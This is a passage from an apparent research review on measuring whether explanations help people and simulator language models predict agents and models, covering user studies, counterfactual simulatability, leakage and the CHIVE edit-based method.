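The study is good evidence that path-based explanations helped people predict these agents, but it does not show that people predicted worse with the weaker explanations than with no explanation.

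#### Whether the explanations matched an expert's

Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between path-based and expert explanations, and conclude that the two perform equally well, but they have too little data to support that conclusion. Their test depends only on the pairs in which one kind of explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not, and there were only 16 such pairs. Their *p*-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. A significant result required a split of at least 13 to 3, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage for either kind of explanation.

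#### What the instructions asked for

The introductory slides told participants to predict the agent's action "based on the explanation provided". A participant who followed this literally would predict what the explanation implied, even if they thought it was wrong. That is a fair test of what the explanation conveys, but it probably exaggerates how much an explanation would help or mislead someone who was free to ignore it. Asking only "What will the agent do next?" would put participants closer to an operator's position.

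#### Spotting false statements

Participants were not significantly more likely to think an explanation contained an error when it did than when it didn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations, so developers have to prevent them. That conclusion is reasonable as a precaution, but the estimate is very imprecise. The odds ratio was 1.6, and the standard error implies a range from about 0.3 to 10, so a larger study might find that people have some ability to spot errors.

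As with GPT-4, real errors made no significant difference to people's predictions. In one of the four comparisons, between path-based and expert explanations, errors that people only thought they had noticed were associated with less accurate predictions. Participants may have dismissed correct explanations because they mistrusted some detail, but the study cannot show whether the mistrust came first.

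### What people liked and what helped them

In the other four cases, participants read two explanations side by side and indicated on a five-point scale which was more helpful for understanding the agent's next action. This time the animation included what the agent did next. The results differ from the prediction results in two places:

| Path-based explanation compared with | Effect on correct predictions | Preference |
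|---|---|---|
| Template | more with path-based | strongly for path-based |
| Record-based | more with path-based | no significant difference |
| Expert | no significant difference | for the expert's |

People predicted the agent's behaviour far better with the path-based explanations than with the record-based ones, but did not significantly prefer them. A researcher who had collected only preferences would therefore have concluded that giving the language model the agent's decision path made no difference to readers. People preferred the expert's explanations to the path-based ones, but did not predict significantly better with the expert's.

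The interviews suggest one reason. Some participants approved of explanations that they knew did not match the agent's strategy. They were apparently judging plausibility, meaning whether the explanation gave a sensible reason for the action. They had even seen what the agent did next, so they could have noticed when it did not follow the stated strategy.

The first version of the study, published by Zhang and colleagues in 2023, measured only preferences. It showed 32 people ten situations each and asked them to choose between explanations. They preferred the language model's explanations to templates, and did not prefer a human's explanations to the language model's. Participants in the later study did prefer the human's. The two results don't contradict each other, because the explanations, questions and participants all differed, but they show that a claim that a model's explanations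 are "as good as a human's" may not hold in another study if it rests on preferences.

In a follow-up in 2023, five participants could also ask the language model questions about its explanations. They mostly found this unhelpful when the agent behaved as they expected, and helpful when it explored every room before rescuing anyone. Zhang and colleagues did not ask them to predict the agent's behaviour afterwards, so it is unclear whether the answers improved their understanding or only made the odd behaviour seem more acceptable.

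Studies of other systems have also found a mismatch between ratings and predictions. Hase and Bansal did not find that ratings predicted how much an explanation helped, and Towers and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their Ms. Pac-Man experiments.

### Explanations for teams of agents

*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) reports two studies of teams of agents, with 20 and 21 participants. Ratings and performance agreed in the second study but not in the first.

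Each agent in these teams has its own policy and sees only nearby squares. For example, several robots may rescue victims and put out fires without a central controller. The team is hard to describe because the order in which the robots finish their tasks can change from run to run.

#### A summary that people used well but hardly preferred

The first study tested summaries of the whole team's behaviour. Boggess and colleagues used a Hasse diagram, which records which tasks must come before others and leaves the remaining order open. Participants saw this information as a table of who does what and a list of ordering rules, for the three most frequent plans in 100 runs. The comparison summary was a separate flowchart for each robot, with the robot's most likely sequence of tasks highlighted.

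Separate flowcharts of each robot's most likely task can mislead. In an invented example, robot 1 puts out the fire in 40 of 100 runs while robot 2 rescues a victim. In the other 60 runs, robot 2 puts out the fire while robot 1 goes to the north room 30 times and the south room 30 times. Each robot's most likely task is putting out the fire, so the two flowcharts suggest that both do it in the same run, which never happens.

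Participants answered six questions using each summary, such as whether one task always has to come before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers with the new summary and 3.1 with the flowcharts. But on seven five-point ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trustworthiness, the new summary scored significantly higher only on completeness. Even that difference could be due to chance, because seven independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level have about a 30 per cent probability of producing at least one false positive.

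The ratings hardly differed, although participants already knew how many questions they had got right and might have been expected to favour the summary they had done better with. Boggess and colleagues suggest that this is because people were more familiar with flowcharts.

#### Explanations that people both used and liked

The second study examined answers to specific questions, such as when two agents do a task, why they fail to do it, or what the team does next. The new explanations separated what must happen from what may happen. For example, task A must be complete before agents 2 and 4 can do task C, and task B may also need to be complete. The rival explanations combined separate accounts of each agent and contained no "may" conditions.

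For the "why not" questions, participants saw a map on which the agents had failed to do a task, along with an explanation. They then had to predict what would happen on a second map. This is close to a counterfactual test, because participants had to apply the explanation to a changed situation.

Participants gave significantly more correct answers with the new explanations for all three kinds of question, and rated them higher on all seven scales. So ratings and performance can agree, perhaps most easily when one explanation is so much better that readers notice. The differences in performance were very large, at 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations. This may be partly because the rival explanations left out uncertain tasks that participants needed to answer the questions.

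Neither study had a condition without an explanation, so neither measured simulatability gain. They are evidence that one kind of explanation works better than another, but the rival explanations may have been better or worse than no explanation.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A sentence can have the form of an explanation but contain no information about the agent. For example, "The engineer went east because its policy selected that action" gives a reason that would fit any agent and any move. If such sentences raise trust, then a rise in trust after a real explanation is poor evidence that the explanation's content caused it.

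The evidence on whether explanations raise trust is mixed. Ehsan and Riedl described people who took a robot's unlabelled numbers as a sign of intelligence, which suggests that an explanation does not always need content to raise trust. Winikoff, however, found no significant difference in trust between people who received explanations and people who did not. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* mentions a study of a program that guesses people's ages from photographs, in which none of the explanations affected trust.

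Researchers can test whether the mere presence of an explanation raises trust by giving one group no explanation, another an empty one and a third a real one. If the second group trusts the agent more than the first, it does. Only the difference in trust between the second and third groups can be due to the explanation's content. The same groups can also predict what the agent will do. If an explanation increases trust without improving these predictions, people have more confidence in the agent but no better idea of when it will go wrong.

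### In defence of ratings

Ratings are still worth collecting, because an operator who finds explanations tedious may stop reading them. Few people, for example, would want to read a template's whole decision path every time the engineer moved. Participants disliked the templates, and they also predicted less well with them than with a language model's version of the same rules.

Some uses, such as companion characters in games, also depend on satisfaction more than on prediction.

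Prediction tests are also narrow. Someone can predict the next step correctly for the wrong reason, as GPT-4 did with the agent on a fixed route. A person who understands an agent's strategy can still miss the next step because they cannot tell which of two unexplored rooms it will visit first. An operator who knows when to take over may not need to know the next step. Das and colleagues tested something closer to this operator's skill when they asked people to identify why a kitchen robot had failed and choose a remedy.

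These points are reasons to use more than one measure, and to choose the measure that matches the claim:

| Measure | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of clarity, satisfaction or trust | People find the explanation acceptable and may go on using it | Whether it is true, and whether they learned anything |
| Preference between two explanations | People would rather read this one | Whether either explanation helps |
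| Gain in predicting the next action | People can better anticipate the agent in situations like those tested | Whether they know why it acts that way |
| Gain in predicting changed situations | People know more about what the agent's behaviour depends on | Whether they would make better decisions when working with it |

When ratings and predictions conflict, the claim that an explanation is informative has to be based on the predictions. If people predict the agent well with an explanation but dislike it, the developer can often improve the wording. Better wording may make matters worse when people like an explanation that does not help them predict the agent, because it makes the explanation more convincing.

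It helps to collect both measures from the same people for the same explanations. *InterroLang* did this with six participants, who guessed a model's output and then marked each explanation they had used as helpful or unhelpful. But four of the six had written the paper, so they knew far more about the system than an ordinary user would.

### Small samples, students and simple games

The two studies of agent teams had about 20 participants each, and the search-and-rescue study had 29. Studies of this size can detect large effects but cannot measure them precisely. The odds ratio of 4.0 in the search-and-rescue study could plausibly be as low as 1.5 or as high as 11. Small studies will also often miss a moderate difference, so finding no difference between two explanations is weak evidence that they are equally good.

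The number of answers can make a study look larger than it is. The 81 usable comparisons between path-based and record-based explanations came from at most 29 people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so these comparisons provide less information than 81 comparisons from different people would.

Most participants were students. Boggess and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, and the average ages were about 23 and 24. Zhang and colleagues found that age and English proficiency were significantly related to some of their results, but their sample was too narrow to draw conclusions. Students may learn the rules of an unfamiliar game faster than many operators, but experienced operators may already predict the agent well, which would leave less for an explanation to add.

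The agents are simple too. The search-and-rescue game has 20 rooms, and each of its policies fits in one sentence. A participant who understands that the engineer explores first can predict most of its decisive moves. A policy with many exceptions would need a longer explanation, and people might remember only part of it. A good explanation could therefore improve predictions less for a more complicated agent, although people would also have more to learn.

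Adding participants makes the results more precise for the situations in the study, but does not show whether the results hold for other situations or agents. To show that, researchers have to test many situations and many agents, and the number of predictions rises quickly. For example, testing four kinds of explanation for 50 agents, in 20 situations each and with ten people per case, would require 40,000 predictions with explanations, plus additional predictions without them.

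## Using language models in place of human test subjects

A study that needs 40,000 predictions is hardly practical with volunteers, but language models can make that many. Evaluators therefore often replace people with simulator models, language models that read an explanation and predict what another system will do. In a small study, Gyevnár and colleagues had Claude 3.5 predict the goals and actions of simulated cars. In a much larger 2026 study, five simulators made over 400,000 predictions with explanations and as many without.

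An evaluator can also remove the effect of a second try by asking a simulator for the two predictions in separate prompts, since the language model then makes the second without access to the first. However, a simulator may not use an explanation as a person would, and may hardly use it at all.

### Predicting the answer to a changed input

Most of this research concerns language models that answer single questions, not agents that act over many steps. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method, counterfactual simulatability, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a version with five steps:

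1. A language model reads a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The evaluators choose a similar patient, for example one who differs only in age.
3. A simulator sees both patients and the answer for the first, and predicts the model's answer for the second.
4. The simulator predicts again, this time with the explanation.
5. The model answers for the second patient, and the evaluators check both predictions.

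If changing only the patient's age changes the model's answer, age must have affected it. A simulator could predict the change from an explanation that cites the patient's age, but not from one that cites only chest pain.

Chen and colleagues used two measures. Precision is the share of changed inputs for which the prediction based on the explanation matches the model's answer. Generality is the variety of inputs the explanation covers. For example, the explanation "At (1, 0), with only the room to the east unexplored, the engineer goes east" could have perfect precision but covers very few situations. "The engineer explores every room before it removes any rubble" covers many more, so there are more cases in which it could be wrong.

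Precision includes no comparison with predictions made without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore start from the simulatability gain and divide it by the largest gain possible:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 90 to 93 per cent also gives 0.30, because errors fall by 30 per cent in both cases. A negative score means the simulator did worse with the explanation.

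The division magnifies chance differences when the simulator is nearly always right without the explanation. If it gets 98 of 100 predictions right without the explanation, one more correct prediction with it gives a score of 0.50. A score of 1 may also be impossible, because language models answer partly at random. Mayne and colleagues reran two models many times to estimate how a simulator would score if it knew each model's most common answer to every question. The result was 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma 3 27B. The real simulators scored about 0.35 for both, so randomness accounts for only a minority of their errors.

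### What the explanations were worth

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of inputs. Six of their seven datasets contain records of patients, employees, bank customers or people in a US census, and the models made a yes-or-no prediction about each person, such as whether an employee would soon leave. In the seventh, Moral Machines, a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups.

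Explanations raised the simulators' average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Normalised gain | Cases where all five simulators were wrong with the explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 0.11 | 15.1 |
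| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 0.36 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 0.35 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 0.35 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 0.28 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 0.28 | 7.8 |

The smallest models' explanations helped least, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest score.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. The normalised gain was 0.43 for diabetes and only 0.06 for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, Gemma 3 12B scored −0.30, so simulators would have done better without its explanations.

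Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five simulators are wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In one dilemma, the car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the evaluators swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so it spared the women both times. The label is a little too strong for the whole group, though, because the simulators might have got some of these cases wrong even without an explanation.

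Part of the gain came from correcting a bias in the simulators. When the model gave the same answer to both inputs, simulators without an explanation wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 20 per cent for simulators with one. Any text that made the first answer seem more settled might have produced some of this reduction, even if it contained nothing true about the model. Mayne and colleagues did not test an empty explanation, which would have shown how much of the reduction came about this way.

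The size of the gain also depends on the simulator. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, while Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, rose from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. The normalised gains were 0.34 and 0.23, so the stronger simulator gained less even after allowing for its smaller room for improvement. Gemini 3 Flash made about a sixth as many predictions, which may account for some of the difference. Scores from studies with different simulators are therefore not directly comparable.

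### Borrowed explanations

Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations contain anything specific to that model. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer to the same question, and the simulators used the replacement to predict the original model's behaviour.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet cited low pay, an entry-level job, age and education. The evaluators then changed the record to show more education and a longer time at the company, and the two models gave different answers. All five simulators predicted the model's new answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

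Such clear cases were unusual. In all five families, models' own explanations did better than ones borrowed from a different model that gave the same answer, but the normalised gain was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher. The borrowed explanations provided 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit, so most of what helped the simulators was not specific to the model being explained.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the small advantage to models' privileged knowledge of themselves, and conclude that models' explanations contain information that nobody could derive from the models' inputs and outputs. The experiment does not establish this, because the models that supplied the borrowed explanations were explaining their own answers and had seen no record of how the original model answered other questions. An outside observer with hundreds of the original model's answers might explain that model better than it explains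 itself. Zhang and colleagues' decision trees rely on this kind of record.

### Choosing the changed inputs

If a change is too slight to matter, the model repeats its answer, which the simulator can predict without an explanation. The explanation may no longer apply if the change is too great. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. A simulator must then predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The simulator can infer from the explanation that the model will compare weights, but not what weight it will use for the dollar bill.

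For the six datasets of records, Mayne and colleagues took the changed inputs from the data instead of writing them. Each is a real record that differs from the original in one or two features, and the selection includes people with each outcome. Using real records avoids impossible cases. An existing method that changes one feature at a time turned one cancer patient into a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. In a check with Qwen3-32B, the normalised gain fell steadily as the number of allowed differences rose from one to three to five.

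Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, show that how useful explanations appear can depend heavily on the follow-up questions used to test them. Using yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, they kept the step-by-step explanations the same and varied the follow-ups. The explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy in predicting GPT-4's answers from 82 to 83 per cent when the follow-up added a relevant fact ("Given that this animal is a large wild tiger, is it a good pet?"), and from 33 to 56 per cent when it changed a word of degree, such as "all" to "some".

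Chen and colleagues had language models write the follow-up questions. Hong and Roth followed this approach and prompted for a question whose answer the writer "can confidently guess" from the model's first answer. This could favour questions whose answers are predictable without an explanation. In practice, however, people without an explanation predicted the answers correctly only 46 to 58 per cent of the time.

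### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Even with well-chosen inputs, a simulator may work out the correct answer and assume that the other model will give it. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, looked for this shortcut in tests with text classifiers, including one that sorts biographies by profession and others that sort film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The simulator studied examples of a classifier's outputs, usually with explanations, and then predicted its outputs for new texts.

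The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct class would score 50 per cent. But simulators that received only the task and the names of the classes, with no information about the classifier, scored over 70 per cent on several datasets. They must have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors, presumably because the same texts were difficult for both. A score of 70 per cent after reading an explanation would therefore be no evidence that the explanation helped.

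Adding examples and explanations changed few of the predictions. Three of the four simulators improved slightly, while Llama-3.1-8B got worse. On IMDB film reviews, the simulators gave the correct class nearly every time, whatever information they had about the classifier.

The quality of the explanations also made surprisingly little difference. In a test with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the class "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another cited scholarship and professors as evidence against it. The average score was 71.2 per cent with both methods. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

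Poché and colleagues do not rule out that simulators use explanations. The gains were clearest on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance. Their simulators also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might make more use of an explanation. Task difficulty may be one reason why Mayne and colleagues found larger gains. The models being predicted in their study answered correctly less than 60 per cent of the time overall, so a simulator could not predict them well just by giving the correct answers.

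#### Hiding the names of the classes

ConSim, a protocol that Poché and others published in 2025, replaces class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1 to try to prevent the shortcut. A simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to learn from the examples and explanations which label means "surgeon".

Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations for the wrong reason. They tested a deliberately uninformative method, which they call classes-as-concepts. It works like this:

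1. The evaluators replace "surgeon" with Class_0.
2. The explanation associates Class_0 with the concept "surgeon".
3. The simulator reads a new biography, decides for itself that the person is a surgeon, and answers Class_0.

With the real class names, this explanation would amount to "surgeon, because surgeon". It contains nothing about how the classifier decides, but it scored higher than every real method when the class names were hidden. Removing the word "surgeon" from explanations would not fully solve the problem, because a synonym or a mention of operating theatres would also reveal the label.

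Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had dealt with a simpler kind of leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, in which an explanation reveals the answer that the simulator has to predict. They first had a simulator predict the answer from the explanation alone, without the input. If it succeeded, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and gave the two results equal weight:

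Adjusted gain = ½ (gain with leaking explanations + gain with non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 35 percentage points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The ordinary gain is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 5 = 27 points. The adjusted gain weights the two groups equally, so it is only (35 − 5) / 2 = 15 points, and a method cannot raise it just by leaking the answer more often.

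Counterfactual tests avoid the most obvious leakage because an explanation of the original answer does not usually contain the counterfactual one. However, classes-as-concepts shows that an explanation can also leak what the labels mean, and the simulator can then work out the answer itself.

### How far simulators agree with people

Hong and Roth also gave their test to 28 student volunteers. Each participant saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. They then repeated the task with an explanation included.

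People's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent after they read the explanations. That is roughly 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance or to having a second try. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Persuasive details misled some participants. One changed a correct prediction about whether GPT-4 would consider police officers' work dangerous, because the explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

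The simulators' gains were far larger than people's, averaging about 30 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1, but the comparison is unfair. Simulators could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong prediction, while people had to choose yes or no. In one typical condition, explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 66 to 81 per cent, mostly because it guessed in 92 per cent of cases instead of 77. When it did guess, its accuracy rose only from 86 to 88 per cent.

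People and simulators made the same prediction 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them, apparently with GPT-3.5 as the simulator. Random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement. In the paper's detailed results, agreement averaged about 57 per cent for GPT-4.1, so the more capable simulator did not match people's predictions more often.

With explanations, GPT-3.5 matched people's predictions 82 per cent of the time when the follow-up question added a fact, but only 30 per cent when it reversed an assumption in the original question. In one such reversal, a question about whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins became one about Oscars of the same size, shape and weight as the pins.

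An evaluator could still use simulators to choose between explanation methods if simulators and people ranked the methods in the same order. Hong and Roth do not test this directly, and the low agreement between simulators and people on single predictions suggests that their rankings may differ too. Until someone has compared the rankings for a particular task, a gain for simulators shows only that the explanations help simulators.

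### Which explanations help simulators

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared several kinds of explanation on questions about short passages of text. For each passage, GPT-5 mini saw how a model had answered one question and predicted its answer to another. Some explanations came from the model itself. Others came from software that changes parts of the passage to see which ones most affect the answer. The researchers explained three small open models, and measured the increase in predictions that matched the model's answer exactly:

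| Explanation | Increase in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence, quoted | 10 to 17 |
| The most influential sentence and its key words | 8 to 9 |
| A justification the model gave after answering | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 2 |
| The most influential words alone | −1 to 1 |

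A language model rewrote the influential evidence to make it more readable, but the rewrite was much less useful than a plain quotation. This is encouraging for outside observers, who could obtain the quoted sentences by changing the passage and rerunning the model.

The success of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. In one example, the follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already included the fact that the passage did not mention such an office. The simulator could then correctly predict that the model would give no answer, but the explanation had nearly leaked that outcome.

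Much of the reasoning's benefit also carried over to predicting other models. Llama's reasoning raised exact matches by 24.0 points when GPT-5 mini predicted Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when GPT-5 mini predicted the other two models. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task. This fits the small difference Mayne and colleagues found between models' own explanations and borrowed ones.

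Other tests have not found the same advantage for step-by-step reasoning. In Hong and Roth's study of yes-or-no questions, step-by-step reasoning was slightly less useful than a justification given after the answer. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' final explanations helped simulators more than the models' reasoning did, perhaps because the reasoning was over five times as long. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the type of explanation that worked best in one task will work best in another.

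### Using simulators to test explanations of agents

A capable simulator tends to predict whatever a sensible agent would do, much as GPT-4 tended to assume the Rescue policy. If an agent usually acts sensibly, a simulator can score highly while ignoring the explanation, and the test will reveal little about how well the explanation describes the agent's peculiarities. The recommendations of Poché and colleagues for classifiers suggest some remedies:

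| Recommendation for classifiers | A version for agents |
|---|---|
| Include extra cases where the classifier is wrong | Include extra situations where the agent does something unexpected |
| Include a baseline that only leaks the labels | Include an explanation that only names the action or reveals what hidden labels mean |
| Use several simulators, prefer better ones, and report each separately | Do the same, and check some of the predictions against people's |
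| Repeat the test enough times, and report the size and significance of effects | Rerun both the agent and the simulator |
| Use new or difficult tasks | Use games with unfamiliar rules, where common sense is a poor guide |

To find situations where an agent acts unexpectedly, an evaluator can ask several language models what a sensible agent would do in each situation, then run the actual agent and note where it does something else. The evaluator can then draw half of the test from these situations and half from the rest, so that a simulator that always predicts the sensible action would score only 50 per cent.

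This selection has two pitfalls. If the agent acts partly at random, no explanation could predict many of its unexpected actions. The evaluator should therefore rerun each situation and keep it only if the agent usually does the same thing. Simulators also vary from run to run, so a simulator that got the selected situations wrong once will probably get some of them right the next time, even without an explanation. After choosing the situations, the evaluator should measure accuracy without the explanation again, preferably with a different simulator.

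The evaluator should still report accuracy in ordinary use as well. In this invented example, the agent acts sensibly in 90 per cent of ordinary situations:

| | Right when the agent acts sensibly (%) | Right when it does something unexpected (%) | Balanced test (%) | Ordinary use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 100 | 0 | 50 | 90 |
| With explanation | 94 | 60 | 77 | 90.6 |

The explanation gives the simulator a good deal of information about when the agent will do something unexpected, but it also makes the simulator predict unexpected actions that don't happen. In ordinary use, the two effects almost cancel out, so whether the explanation is worthwhile depends on which errors do more harm. An operator may accept some false alarms in return for anticipating a dangerous action.

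Hiding names can make common sense less useful, but it requires the same care as with classifiers. An evaluator could call rubble "object A", so that the name doesn't suggest that an engineer will clear it. An explanation revealing that object A is rubble would then let the simulator use common assumptions about disaster sites again, which would help it predict a Rescue engineer's actions even if the explanation contained nothing about the engineer's policy.

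A borrowed explanation can also serve as the comparison sentence that fits the scene but describes a rival policy. If the simulator predicts the Search engineer's later moves equally well from the Rescue engineer's explanation of the same move east, then the Search engineer's own explanation is not discriminative, even if the gain is large.

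## Explaining language-model agents with counterfactual experiments

A language-model agent gives an outside observer some options that a robot does not. The observer can ask the agent why it did something. Because the agent's input is mostly text, the observer can change one word and leave everything else the same. The observer can also usually run the same input dozens of times, at little expense, to find out how often the agent does the same thing.

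An agent's own explanation is easy to get but may be wrong. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a prompt that lists 14 television shows and asks for a short story about any two of them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its written reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was also first on the list. When the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 runs. Someone choosing two shows at random would pick it about as often, so there is little sign that popularity mattered.

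Experiments like this turn an explanation into a claim that an edit would change the behaviour. "It picked the show because it was first on the list" implies that moving the show will make the model pick it less often. In symbols, the effect of an edit *e* on a behaviour *b* is

Effect = P(*b* | edited prompt *e*(*x*)) − P(*b* | original prompt *x*)

and the observer estimates each probability by running the prompt many times and counting. As with any black-box test, this leaves open how the network computes its answer.

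### How CHIVE finds and tests explanations

Karvonen and colleagues automated these experiments in a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It works as follows:

1. **Sample.** Run the model under study 30 times on each prompt. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 9 per cent come from collections that include tool use or a developer's standing instructions.
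2. **Flag.** Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the 30 responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It then writes a yes-or-no question that identifies this behaviour in a single response.
3. **Edit.** Opus changes the prompt, runs the model 30 more times and compares the results. It tries 5 to 15 edits, some to confirm its explanation and some to test rival ones. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
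4. **Verify.** Opus, acting as a separate judge, reviews the experiments and scores from 1 to 10 how well they support the explanation. For their main tests, the researchers kept investigations that averaged at least 8 over five such reviews.

The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the rates are comparable and Opus cannot redefine the behaviour to fit its explanation once it has the results.

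#### A mistake about random numbers

In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script's randomNum function takes two numbers, max and min. It multiplies a random fraction below 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9.

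Gemma misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When Opus renamed max and min to a and b, without changing what the function does, Gemma made the mistake in 1 response out of 30. Other edits had these effects:

| Edit | Responses with the mistake (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87 |
| Rename max and min to a and b | 3 |
| Rename them to multiplier and offset | 10 |
| Rename them to range and offset | 20 |
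| Rename them to upper and lower | 57 |
| Rename only max, to a | 17 |
| Rename only min, to offset | 7 |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93 |
| Add a comment on what each number does | 73 |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43 |

CHIVE's explanation is that Gemma relies too much on names that suggest the limits of a range. The words "upper" and "lower" cause the mistake as well as "max" and "min", so a reader can predict that "highest" and "lowest" probably would too. The mistake was just as common without the rest of the script, which evidently has little to do with it.

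The explanation may still be incomplete. CHIVE asked Gemma to find bugs to test whether it was leaving a bug unmentioned to seem helpful, and rejected that idea because the mistake remained common. But the request halved the error rate, and a fall of 44 percentage points is too large to dismiss, so how carefully Gemma checks the code also seems to matter.

#### What counts as a true claim

Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's explanations to be partly wrong, so they take up to four single claims from each investigation to test, rather than using the explanations as the standard of truth. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if the change was 15 points or less, and they discard claims in between.

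With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after it, chance would almost never move a rate by 50 points, so the "true" labels are fairly reliable. Each false claim was a hypothesis that Opus had considered worth testing, so a predictor cannot spot them just by rejecting claims that sound implausible.

Software then filters out claims if the cause is vague, the effect does not recur when another agent writes the edit, or the edit changes several things at once. For Gemma, this reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

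### What a model's activations added

CHIVE needs only black-box access, but Karvonen and colleagues also used its claims to find out whether looking inside a model helps. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a claim about an edit, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions, Opus could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it runs. They tested three tools:

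- An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** writes a description of the activations at a chosen point in the text.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks the activations down into a small number of active features, each with a short label.

The table gives the results for Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison. The score is AUROC, the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

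| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript alone, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The researchers got the same result with Qwen3-8B as the model under study. They also varied the number of tool calls and had another model spend a night trying to improve the prompts, but neither helped.

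The tools' output rarely linked a cause to an effect. Karvonen and colleagues checked this for the natural-language autoencoder, using 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Its descriptions stated that the edited feature caused the behaviour in only three cases, or 0.6 per cent. They contained weaker clues in 47 per cent, but also in 30 per cent of cases where the edit had no effect. Most of those clues repeated what was already clear from the transcript.

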